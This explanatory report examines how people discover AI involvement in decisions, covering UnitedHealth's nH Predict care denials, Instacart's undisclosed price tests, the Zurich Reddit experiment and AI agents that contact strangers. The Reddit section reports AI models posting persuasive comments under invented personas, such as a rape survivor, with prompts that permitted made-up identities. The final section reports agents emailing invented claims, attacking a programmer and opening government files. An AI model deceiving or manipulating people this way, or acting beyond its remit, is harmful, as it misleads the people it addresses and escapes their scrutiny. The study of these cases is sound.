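| 900 | 10% | 100 | 10% | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| 950 | about 9.5% | 50 | 20% | 90 of 100 | 95% |

In the first row, patients and their doctors are good at recognising wrong denials, so they appeal against many of those and almost none of the rest. In the second, they appeal against wrong and correct denials at the same rate. The reversal rate equals the error rate only in this case. In the third, the patients with the strongest cases are often too ill to appeal. An outsider who sees only the appeals can't tell these insurers apart, but can conclude that at least 9 per cent of the denials were wrong, because 90 appeals succeeded, and that at most 99 per cent were, because 10 failed.

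The same calculation for Medicare Advantage in 2024 gives a minimum of about 9 per cent and a maximum of about 98 per cent. Even the minimum represents roughly 380,000 denials that insurers reversed in full or in part. This is an imperfect count of mistakes, because an insurer may reverse a reasonable decision when a doctor sends records it hadn't seen.

An insurer may also concede an appeal because it isn't worth fighting. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth usually does not contest appeals that reach an administrative law judge, so that no case goes further. If so, some reversals in their 90 per cent figure result from the company's legal tactics and are weak evidence about the patient's condition. The figure also appears to leave out decisions by the outside reviewers, who rejected appeals by Kell, Perry and others.

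Even an accurate error rate for denials would not measure how often nH Predict is wrong. Suppose the tool estimates how long 10,000 patients will need care, and 1,000 of them lose coverage, 300 wrongly. Then 30 per cent of the denials are wrong, but the wrong denials affect only 3 per cent of the patients. Judging the tool would require comparing its estimates with the time all 10,000 patients needed, including those who needed less than it predicted.

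### Correcting one case at a time

An outside reviewer can restore a patient's coverage but can't order the insurer to change its software. UnitedHealth accepts that these reviewers can reverse individual denials, but it disputes the plaintiffs' conclusion that no single appeal can challenge the process behind the denials. A company could learn from the appeals it loses, but it would need to link them to the software, as any deployer must with complaints that never mention AI.

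To do that, UnitedHealth would have to record the estimated length of every stay, the dates of the reviews, the treating doctor's recommendation, the day coverage ended and the result of any appeal. It could then check whether coverage tends to end close to the estimated date even when the treating doctor recommends a longer stay. It could also check whether patients win more appeals when the estimate is much shorter than the doctor's recommendation. If they do, the estimates are probably influencing decisions they should not.

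Those records still wouldn't show mistakes that nobody appealed. To find these, the insurer could ask independent doctors to review a random sample of unappealed denials. In the table's first row, 210 of the 900 unappealed denials are wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about 23 mistakes. In the second row, it would contain about 90, so the review would distinguish two insurers with identical appeal records.

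An insurer has a financial reason not to look for mistaken denials that nobody appealed. If each denial in the first row saves $6,000, those 210 mistakes save it $1.26 million. A patient who goes home too early may fall and return to hospital, as several plaintiffs say happened to them, and the insurer may then pay more than it saved. But it will notice this only if it compares hospital admissions with the earlier denials.

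A 2024 federal rule requires insurers to post their approval and denial rates every year, and the first figures appeared by 31 March 2026. The rates combine all medical services except prescription drugs, so millions of approved scans could hide an unusually high denial rate for nursing stays. The published rates also don't separate decisions that involved an algorithm from those that didn't.

### Rules on who decides and what patients learn

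Before a Medicare Advantage insurer denies care on medical grounds, federal rules require a physician or another suitably qualified health professional to review the denial. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, told insurers that software could help predict how long a patient would stay, but that they could not end the patient's care based on the prediction alone.

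The Goldsmith Awards credit STAT's series with prompting new federal rules. The series may have prompted the 2024 guidance, but the agency proposed its main rule on individual coverage decisions in December 2022, before the first article appeared.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, also allows only licensed clinicians to deny coverage on medical grounds. It requires insurers to address their use of AI in their written policies, which few patients are likely to read. The act probably does little for people like Lokken, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage.

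None of these rules requires an insurer to tell a patient, in the letter ending her care, that software estimated the length of her stay. Since 1 January 2026, insurers have had to give specific reasons for refusing a request for approval, according to California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High*. An insurer could presumably comply by describing the patient's condition without mentioning the software, as American lenders can in the reasons they give.

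Requiring a clinician to decide also achieves little if the clinician barely looks at the file. Patients of another insurer, Cigna, allege that its doctors used an automated tool to deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Formally, a doctor made each of those decisions. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that the patients asked a court on 30 October to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. To test such a rule, a regulator would need to know how long doctors spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software.

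### The lawsuit in 2026

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrode them. The two that survived are for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise. The plaintiffs could appeal a denial without knowing about nH Predict, but in this lawsuit they have to prove what it did.

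A discovery order of 9 March 2026 should help the plaintiffs. UnitedHealth must hand over documents going back to January 2017 on its handling of claims for skilled nursing care. It must also produce documents on how nH Predict works, what the company designed it to achieve and how its internal AI Review Board supervised it. The order also covers care coordinators' performance evaluations and disciplinary records, which could show whether the alleged 1 per cent target existed. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the tool's source code, rules or data, or the medical guidelines behind it. The plaintiffs may therefore find out how employees used the estimates but have trouble testing their accuracy.

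The plaintiffs also say members paid too much for their plans, because their premiums covered a human review they didn't get. A court could compensate them on that basis without deciding how many more days of care each person needed. In September, UnitedHealth added the defence that courts may not question prices filed with a regulator. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs had objected that the company had known about their theory for years and raised the defence too late.

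The court has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs may represent other members. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives them until 31 December 2026 to ask. The case should be ready for trial in about December 2027, more than five years after UnitedHealth stopped paying for Lokken's care.

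## Instacart's price tests, found by comparing shoppers

Gene Lokken's family knew that UnitedHealth had stopped paying for his care, whatever part software had played. Someone who overpays for groceries online may not know that she has. Instacart, which sells groceries online from other companies' shops, shows each customer one price per item. A customer who sees crackers at $4.89 can't tell from her screen that another customer sees them at $3.99. She can't tell from the shelf price either, because some shops charge more on Instacart than in their aisles.

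Instacart told retailers on its website that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment", according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). Instacart called the price changes "negligible" for any one shopper.

### The same basket at the same moment

Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive advocacy group, investigated Instacart's pricing with Consumer Reports, which tests products for its members, and More Perfect Union, a nonprofit news organisation. Instacart was openly advertising its pricing software to retailers, and the Groundwork team wrote on the website Common Dreams that they "had a feeling" the company might be experimenting on shoppers. The investigation did not start from a customer's complaint.

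In September 2025, the investigators ran five tests at three Safeway and two Target shops. In each test, volunteers opened Instacart at the same time, entered the same shop's address and put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets. They took screenshots of the prices but didn't buy anything. Four tests took place over video calls. For the fifth, the volunteers sat together in a conference room in Washington, D.C. Its results looked no different from the others, which suggests the volunteers' locations did not explain the price gaps.

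In all, 437 people sent in prices. The investigators discarded submissions with missing items, wrong package sizes and other errors, and analysed the remaining 193. They found more than one price for 74 per cent of the items. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13 per cent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 per cent. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper.

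Totals for whole baskets varied by about 7 per cent. The investigators estimated from this that a household of four could face a difference of about $1,200 a year. That figure seems to be the difference between always getting the highest total and always getting the lowest. If the software assigned people at random and reshuffled them between tests, few households would come near either extreme.

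It is also hard to say how many shoppers overpaid, because the screenshots don't show what an item would have cost without a test. At a Safeway in Seattle, 8 per cent of the volunteers saw Wheat Thins crackers at $3.99, 8 per cent at $4.31, 22 per cent at $4.69 and 62 per cent at $4.89, so 92 per cent saw a price above the lowest. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a slide presentation by two people from the investigating organisations, uses the same percentage for whole baskets to dispute Instacart's claim that most customers see the standard price. But both statements would be true if $4.89 was the standard price and the software was giving everyone else a discount. The average price was about $4.73. If everyone would otherwise have paid $4.89, the test saved shoppers 16 cents a box on average, and if everyone would have paid $4.31, it cost them 42 cents.

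### What the software did

Instacart says it never based the tests on personal data, demographics or individual shopping behaviour. It told the investigators it assigned customers at random to test groups, by product category and location.

According to Instacart, the AI helped retailers run the experiments and learn from the results, though random assignment itself doesn't require AI. Instacart bought Eversight, which made AI pricing software, in 2022. It claimed that the software could raise a shop's sales by 1 to 3 per cent and its profit on each extra sale by 2 to 5 per cent. In 2024, Instacart's chief executive told investors that the algorithms helped identify which kinds of product made customers more price-sensitive, and set prices accordingly.

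That use of the results could cause a harm that comparing shoppers would miss. Suppose a test shows that people buy nearly as many crackers at $4.89 as at $4.31, and the shop then charges everybody $4.89. All later screenshots would show the same price, although shoppers would be paying up to 58 cents more than before.

The investigators' data fit Instacart's claim that assignment was random. They found no meaningful link between the prices and the volunteers' age, race, gender, income or use of Instacart. With 193 people spread over five tests, they could have missed a weak link, and they had not asked the Safeway volunteers about their shopping history. Gardner and Gedye point out that Instacart and Eversight patents describe grouping customers by purchase history, age and income. Instacart replied that patents use broad language to keep options open. A patent is weak evidence of what a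 company did. However, Instacart told the investigators that food brands advertising on its platform may use data about customers' behaviour to decide on discounts, and discounts also change what shoppers pay.

Even a shopper who discovered the price difference could have blamed the wrong company. Instacart said that retailers control their own prices on its platform, but Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it had been copying Target's public prices, adding its own charge, and working out how large that charge should be.

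### Thirteen days

The three organisations published their findings on 9 December 2025, and Instacart ended the tests on 22 December. It had been offering them to retailers since 2023, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* describes what happened in between. A senator announced a bill against individualised pricing on the first day. At least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, and Reuters reported that the FTC had opened an investigation. Instacart said it had listened to its customers, but a possible federal case may have mattered more. Most of those customers could object only because the investigators had told them about the tests.

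Instacart still lets retailers and food brands test promotions, so a shop could list crackers at $4.89 for everybody and offer a third of its customers 50 cents off. Instacart declined to say how many customers its price tests had affected.

### Objectionable, but perhaps lawful

No court or regulator appears to have ruled that the price tests were illegal. American law generally lets shops charge people different prices, as they do with student discounts. Groundwork Collaborative argues that the FTC could treat the tests as unfair competition or as an unfair or deceptive practice, but nobody has yet won such a case.

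Their argument is stronger for the "original" prices that Instacart crossed out to show a discount. All the volunteers at one Seattle Safeway could buy a box of saltine crackers for $3.99, but some saw an original price of $5.93, others $5.99 and others $6.69. FTC guidance says that a discount can be deceptive if the original price is fictitious. Instacart might be able to defend these discounts if customers had been paying each of those original prices beforehand.

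In the same month, Instacart agreed to refund $60 million to customers to settle an FTC case about delivery fees and subscriptions. The settlement doesn't show that the price tests were unlawful.

### New York's label

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025, requires some businesses to put this sentence beside a price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it. She must first write to the business and give it time to comply, and can then seek a court order and penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, according to Mondaq's *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is In Effect*.

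The National Retail Federation sued to stop the Act before it took effect. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) calls the label "misleading and ominous" and says that retailers use customers' data to save customers money. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case on 8 October 2025, which allowed the state to begin enforcing the Act. The New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026) explains that he found the label factual and uncontroversial, so the state had to meet only a relaxed standard to justify it. The federation appealed, and the Attorney General filed that brief in February 2026. The Act stays in force unless a court blocks it or overturns the ruling.

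The Act could not have applied to the prices in the investigators' main tests, which were collected outside New York two months before it took effect. It did apply to New York customers during the last weeks of Instacart's testing. In January 2026, the Attorney General, Letitia James, told Instacart that it had "buried" its disclosures on a page customers could reach only through fine print. Instacart says it complied fully, according to Godoy (2026), in *New York AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Information About Price Tests*.

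A randomly varied price may need the label, depending on how the software keeps track of who gets which price. The Act covers prices that fluctuate with conditions and that an algorithm sets using personal data. Personal data means any data that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device.

| How the software sets the price | Do shoppers see different prices at the same moment? | Does the price need a label? |
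|---|---|---|
| It raises everyone's price when stock runs low | No | No |
| It draws a price at random on every visit | Yes | Probably not |
| It draws a price at random, then links it to the customer's account | Yes | Unclear |
| It uses the customer's past purchases to raise her price | Yes | Yes |
| It uses her past purchases to lower her price | Yes | Yes, with some exceptions |

Instacart's tests may belong in the third row. Most volunteers fell into a few groups whose members saw the same price for every item. If the software had drawn each price separately from three equally likely options, two shoppers choosing the same 15 items would see identical prices for all of them about once in 14 million times. So it must have assigned shoppers to groups. To keep a customer in the same group on her next visit, it would have to recognise her account or device.

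An account number is personal data under the Act's definition, so a literal reading could require a label. But the software would use the number only to remember the result of a random draw. Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price*, a law firm's briefing, reports that James's letter described the practice as using a consumer's behaviour and other personal data to inform the price. On that description, a random price would need no label. This narrower reading seems more likely, so New Yorkers in a random test could have paid different prices without seeing a label. The company is the first to judge whether a price needs one, much as employers decide whether New York City's hiring-tool law covers them.

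Groundwork Collaborative points out that a shopper who does see the label doesn't learn which data the company used or whether the data raised or lowered the price, so a customer getting a personal discount may see the same label as one who is overpaying. In November 2025 the Attorney General's office asked New Yorkers to report algorithmic prices that lacked a proper label, but such prices are as hard for them to report as a missing hiring-tool notice.

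Several places have since gone further and banned the use of personal data to charge people different prices. New Jersey's governor used the $1,200 estimate to support her state's ban (WHYY, *New Jersey Gov. Sherrill signs the Fair Price Protection Act*). New York's legislature passed a ban in June 2026, but the governor had not signed it by mid-November, when the New York City Council approved its own (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). The city's bill covers algorithms that use personal data to offer customers different prices (EPIC, *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*). If Instacart's account is right, the city's ban might not have stopped its tests either.

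### Comparing people instead of waiting for complaints

The investigators found the price differences without a notice from Instacart. No volunteer had to suspect her own price, because one organisation's suspicion was enough to set up the tests. Two screenshots from the same moment showed $3.99 and $4.89, so people could see that the software was showing customers different prices without understanding how it worked.

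A larger group is more likely to discover a price that few people get. If 5 per cent of customers see a different price from the rest, two people who compare screens will discover it less than 10 per cent of the time. A group of 39, the average number of usable submissions per test, will discover it about 86 per cent of the time.

The comparison has to be exact. The investigators had to leave out volunteers who chose the wrong size of cereal box, and if one person had checked at noon and another at three, an ordinary price change could have looked like unequal treatment. The investigators also needed lawful access. Ordinary customers can fill a basket without paying, but a researcher who opens false accounts or collects prices with a program may break a website's terms. The work also costs money, since staff guided volunteers through hour-long sessions and then had to discard more than half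 of the submissions. Foundation grants helped Consumer Reports pay for its work.

Comparing different people can show that prices differ, but changing one thing at a time can also show why. Smalley describes how a reporter for a San Francisco news outlet changed a web browser's location and found lower prices for the same New York hotel rooms when the browser appeared to be in Phoenix or the Midwest.

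Matched test applications do the same for hiring. Researchers send employers pairs of applications from invented applicants who are equally qualified but differ in one respect, such as apparent age. If the younger applicants get more interviews across many pairs, the researchers have evidence that no single applicant could gather. One pair proves little, because a recruiter with time for only one interview may choose between equal candidates by chance. If younger applicants get interviews 10 per cent of the time and older ones 7 per cent, researchers need roughly 1,350 applications of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap.

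Even then, they can't tell from the replies whether software or a recruiter caused the difference. The invented applicants also have no past on LinkedIn or GitHub, so the test may not work properly on a tool that draws on such sources, as Kistler and Bhaumik allege Eightfold's does. Unlike filling an online basket, sending the applications also takes up recruiters' time.

Medical decisions are even harder to compare from outside the company. Two patients rarely have the same injuries, living situation and chances of recovery, and an investigator can't send a fictitious patient to a nursing home to see when UnitedHealth stops paying. With the company's permission or a court order, she could run matched patient records through nH Predict and see how its estimates changed, but this wouldn't show whether the estimates shortened anyone's care.

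## The Reddit persuasion experiment and the effects of telling people

Volunteers found Instacart's price differences by comparing screens, but that method wouldn't work on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where everyone reads the same comments. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments there without telling anyone. Members found out on 26 April 2025, when the moderators announced it. The announcement changed what readers knew but not the comments themselves, so this case allows a before-and-after comparison that the others don't.

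### What the researchers posted

Reddit is a discussion site divided into forums run by volunteer moderators. On r/changemyview, which has almost four million users, people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. A poster who changes her mind, even partly, awards a "delta" to whoever persuaded her. The forum bans undisclosed AI-written comments.

The researchers described their method in a draft summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each new post to one of three treatments. In the "generic" treatment, AI models saw only the post. In the "personalised" treatment, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from her past posts and comments. The third treatment used a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas. In every treatment, the software wrote 16 possible replies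 and another model chose one by knockout tournament. An account posted the chosen reply after a random delay of at least ten minutes. The researchers say they read every comment first to check that it was harmless.

The moderators counted about 1,700 comments, according to *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783. The public archive contains 1,532.

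Many of the comments included invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another that wrote "as a Black man" against Black Lives Matter, and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used an AI model to label the archived comments and found that 43 per cent claimed a personal identity or experience. They checked 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors.

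Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* quotes a planned prompt that forbade lying about facts but allowed the model to "make up a persona". The models' instructions also included the false claim that the users had given informed consent.

### How persuasive the comments were

According to the draft, personalised comments received a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic ones 17 per cent and those from the specially trained model 9 per cent. Human commenters received one about 3 per cent of the time.

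The gap may be smaller than that. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those later deleted, leaving 478. If the three groups were equal in size, the AI comments received about 70 deltas on those 478 posts. If nobody awarded a delta on the other 583, the success rate across all the posts was about 7 per cent, which is two or three times the human rate rather than about five times. The Decoder's totals for the whole experiment, 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, give a similar rate, about 8 per cent. The human rate might also change under the same calculation.

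Willison also pointed out that the experiment may have shown that debaters who invent their life stories beat debaters who don't, whether or not a machine does the writing. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *'We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person'*, add that the researchers did not control for other bots on the forum, so some of the accounts that changed their views may have been bots. A delta also records what someone was willing to say in public that day, and they may have gone back to their old opinion a week later.

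Still, the comments were plausibly more persuasive than most people's. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments in which participants talked with either a person or an AI without being told which, and the AI was more persuasive.

### What the ethics committee advised

The researchers wrote in their draft that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports the university's account, which is that the committee received the request in April 2024 and called the study "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers neither informed the participants nor followed the rules. Alpert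 and Adams say that the committee had reviewed a plan for arguments based on values, and that the team never sought approval for the change to personalised arguments.

The researchers replied that people who know about a persuasion attempt behave differently, so "an unaware setting was necessary". *AI out-persuades expert humans* partly met this condition honestly, because its participants consented to a study but did not know whether they were talking to a machine. They still knew they were being studied, which was the Zurich team's objection to laboratory work. But the team could have asked the moderators beforehand, though the moderators say they would have refused.

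### Did anyone notice?

The researchers claim in their draft that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. But they could see only what people wrote in public, and a suspicious member might have reported an account privately. Even so, the moderators appear to have learned of the experiment from the researchers, who contacted them on 17 March 2025, after it had ended.

The researchers started with 34 accounts, and within two weeks Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, hiding their posts from everyone else. The other 13 kept commenting for months. A Reddit spokesperson later told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before anyone disclosed the experiment, while its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote that it had not known about the project. Both statements can be true, because a system can remove fake accounts without detecting that they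 are connected or that AI wrote their posts.

Members had little chance to spot a pattern. By the researchers' count, the surviving accounts together posted 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that gets about 7,000. A member who read 50 comments a day would have seen one of them roughly every eleven days, each time under a different name and with a different life story.

The forum had everything else that a complaint needs: a rule against undisclosed AI, moderators who could act on a report and who soon showed that they cared a great deal about the rule, and members who were used to arguing with what they read. As far as anyone has shown, nobody complained that these accounts broke the rule because nobody recognised them as AI.

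### Forty days of private complaint and four of public anger

The moderators asked the researchers to apologise and not to publish, but the researchers refused, according to The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025). The moderators also complained to the university. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate.

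The moderators then told the members about the experiment on Saturday 26 April. Their post drew about 1,500 comments, and members called the experiment "violating" and "infuriating". On Monday, Lee announced that Reddit would make formal legal demands. By Wednesday the researchers had decided not to publish, and the ethics committee had promised to review such experiments more strictly and to coordinate with online communities beforehand. The researchers also apologised, and one told a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

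When a few informed people complained privately, the result was a warning. Less than a week after the public announcement, the moderators had most of what they had asked for. Nobody can say how much of that was due to the members' anger and how much to Reddit's lawyers, who also acted only after the announcement.

The comparison is limited evidence about the effects of disclosing AI. Members learned in one post that AI had written the comments, that the life stories were false, that software had profiled some of them, and that they had been subjects in an experiment. No group learned only that AI was involved. Some of the anger was surely about secret research, because Facebook users also objected when they learned that the company had altered their news feeds in 2012 to study their moods, and that study involved no chatbots posing as people. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities,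 told The Atlantic that the Reddit case felt "a lot more personal". The evidence also comes from a single forum, whose members had chosen to join a community that bans undisclosed AI and heard the news from angry moderators. People who learned that AI had written a reply from their gas company might not care.

*Reddit says AI bots are too good now some users must verify* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Reddit refined its detection tools and announced in May 2025 that it would use outside services to check that some users were human. Since 31 March 2026, accounts that use automation in permitted ways have carried an "[App]" label on their profiles, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Reddit also promised better tools for reporting suspected bots.

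The label would not have exposed the Zurich accounts, which were pretending to be people. A human verification check might have exposed them, if something had triggered it. According to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*, Reddit looks for signs such as how quickly an account writes, but the researchers had built in a delay before each comment. Reddit's own policies still allow AI-written posts, although moderators can ban them in their forums.

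These changes all concern researchers and accounts, and none would stop a model from inventing a rape survivor when its instructions allow it. The companies that developed the models had an interest in knowing about this (OpenAI's usage policies already required people to disclose automated accounts, as Jaidka and Ahmed note), but a forum member who didn't know AI was involved had no reason to tell them.

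### Why guessing is a poor substitute

Jaidka and Ahmed cite several studies in which users struggled to tell AI-written text from human text, which is a reason to label it. Giovanni Spitale, himself at Zurich, led one of these studies. The Atlantic reports that his participants could not reliably separate real posts from AI-written ones. These studies tested writing, and their results may not carry over to phone calls, where a voice gives different clues.

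Even someone fairly good at recognising AI comments would mostly flag human ones on r/changemyview. Suppose she recognises 70 per cent of AI comments and wrongly suspects 10 per cent of human ones. On a day with 14 AI comments among 7,000, she would flag about 10 AI comments and about 700 human ones, so nearly 99 per cent of her accusations would be false. A moderator who received such reports would soon stop reading them, and many honest members would have to prove they were human.

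The AI comments in the archive differed from human ones on average. About 75 per cent cited outside sources such as laws or research, and 93 per cent disagreed with or corrected the poster, both well above what earlier studies had found in people's comments on the forum. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the AI comments with human ones from the same threads. A researcher with 1,532 comments can see such a difference, but it would not help a reader much to tell whether an AI wrote a single comment, because plenty of people also cite research and disagree.

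### What a label does to persuasion and trust

Labeling a message about public policy as AI-generated may not change its effect on readers. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), some participants were told that AI had written a message, others were told that a person had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label, 94.6 per cent believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

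PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a similar result from a study of 955 people, each of whom believed a conspiracy theory or another claim that most experts would reject. GPT-4o argued against the belief in two rounds, and the conversations could weaken it whether or not people recognised that they were talking to an AI.

Other studies found that people were less swayed when they knew the source was an AI. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged identical arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI rather than a human as the author. In another, people were more willing to act on a model's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they did not know the source, but this advantage disappeared when they did. The survey also cites work in which disclosure made little difference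 when a message suited the reader's personality.

Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. People can call an argument unpersuasive because an AI wrote it and still shift their opinion as much as everyone else. Acting on legal advice is a bigger commitment than agreeing with a paragraph about policy, so readers may care more about who wrote the advice.

Disclosure seems to reduce trust more consistently. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments and found each time that people and organisations were trusted less when they disclosed using AI, mainly because others saw their conduct as less legitimate. *LLM or Human?* (2026), which summarises this work, adds that the loss was smaller among people who view AI favourably. The label may sometimes help. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, suggests that people may listen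 to an argument from an AI that they would ignore from a human.

A label can also disclose more than the use of AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this with British participants in the last week of July 2026, just before the European Union's disclosure duty began to apply. They exchanged two to six messages with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them of a political position. One group saw a card with an "AI-generated" label, and a banner throughout the chat. Another group's card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and the order to hide its goal. The chatbot behaved identically for everyone, since the server running it had no information about what each participant had seen. Telling participants about the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive.

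That result suggests that a plain AI label on the Zurich comments would not have told readers enough. A reader who learned that AI had written a rape survivor's story might have assumed that a real survivor had used it to tidy up his prose, so she also needed to know that the survivor was invented.

These experiments mostly measured opinions and trust rather than complaints. A label that doesn't make a message less persuasive could still let a reader report it to a moderator, because she would know that it broke a rule. Participants in the policy-message study had no moderator to complain to, so its result doesn't show that labels are useless for reporting.

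### When disclosure costs sales

In 2019, Luo and colleagues published an experiment on AI salespeople. Telling customers they were dealing with an AI cut purchases by over 79 per cent, according to *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026). Most of those customers probably had little experience with capable chatbots, so the loss may be much smaller today. But even a small loss gives a company a reason not to tell customers they are dealing with an AI.

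Suppose an AI that doesn't identify itself sells to 50 of every 1,000 customers, at a profit of $100 per sale. This table shows what the company loses by disclosing that the seller is an AI, and how large a penalty for not disclosing it would have to be to cancel the advantage.

| Share of sales lost by disclosing | Profit lost per 1,000 customers | Penalty needed if 1 in 10 offenders is caught | Penalty needed if 1 in 100 is caught |
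|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | $3,950 | $39,500 | $395,000 |
| 20% | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 5% | $250 | $2,500 | $25,000 |

A company that voluntarily discloses its use of AI will lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and the rival can spend the extra profit on reaching more people. A legal duty to disclose removes this disadvantage only if the rival expects to be caught. But customers who believe they spoke to a person don't report the rival, so a regulator that waits for complaints, as New York's did with hiring tools, will hear least about the companies that hide their AI best. It would do better to pose as a customer or demand records showing whether a person or a program handled each conversation.

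Companies that employ people could advertise the fact, and customers would learn to assume that all others use AI, but this works only if an AI can't make the same claim. The Zurich accounts claimed to be human hundreds of times, which made any member who truthfully wrote that he had worked in a shelter a little less believable. Such honest statements need outside proof, which Reddit's checks on users are meant to supply, though a verified human can still paste in text from a chatbot.

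Mandatory disclosure can leave people worse off if a label leads them to reject an AI's legal advice when it is better than a lawyer's, or to hang up on a good offer. This is a fair objection to labels in general, but it justifies secrecy only if the company, which is trying to make a sale, is a good judge of what its customers would want if they knew they were dealing with an AI.

### Labels that people stop noticing

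People may also learn to ignore AI labels, as they do cookie banners. If a shop labels every message that software helped write, even if it only corrected the spelling, the label on a message written entirely by AI will hardly stand out.

The evidence for this is thin. Even the policy-message study, which is sometimes the nearest thing to support, doesn't show it, because 94.6 per cent of its participants believed the labels they saw, so they must have noticed them, and they were persuaded anyway. Experiments also tend to show one or two labels to people who have agreed to pay attention. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and check whether they still remember the hundredth label.

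Label fatigue would matter less for complaints than for persuasion. A woman who ignores the label on a hundred harmless messages may still look for it when the next one costs her money. The label would have to stay attached to the message, where she can find it again, so a banner that disappears when the chat closes would not help her.

### Blaming AI for human mistakes

A label can also lead people to blame the software for something that a person did, though there is only some indirect evidence of this. *LLM or Human?* summarises a study in which readers trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not a label revealed the use of AI, but thought the labelled writer less qualified and less hard-working. Since the label lowered their opinion of the writer without any fault in the writing, people who do find a fault would probably be quick to connect it with the label, though this study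 did not test that.

Suppose a benefits office writes "AI-assisted" on all its decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. The software caused 30 of the mistakes, and staff who typed in the wrong income caused 70. If all 100 claimants blame the AI and the office sends every complaint to the developer, the developer will find no software fault in 70 of them. It may then start to doubt the other 30, while the staff go on typing in the wrong income. The office's managers might not mind, since they can blame the software.

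Even so, these claimants are better off than if they had blamed themselves and said nothing, because an office that keeps proper records can find out what caused each mistake. A more exact label would also help, such as "Software calculated your income from the figures below, and a caseworker made the decision". It takes up little more space than "AI-assisted" and gives the claimant figures to check.

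## AI agents that write to strangers or enter their systems

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as sending messages or using other people's websites. Its operator, the person or organisation running it, may have no connection with the people it reaches. So someone who hears from an agent may not know whom to contact, whereas a claimant who reads "AI-assisted" on a benefits decision at least knows which office to write to.

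In December 2025, the programmer Rob Pike received an email that named the AI that wrote it and the project running it. Two months later, another programmer, Scott Shambaugh, could tell that an agent had probably written a blog post attacking him, but he could not tell who owned the agent. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government portal, and the agency responsible for the portal did not notice.

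### Thank-you letters from AI Village

AI Village is a public experiment that gives models from several companies their own computers and email accounts and sets them shared goals. Its organisers report that the agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks in autumn 2025. Most contained errors or invented claims, and many never arrived because the agents had made up the addresses.

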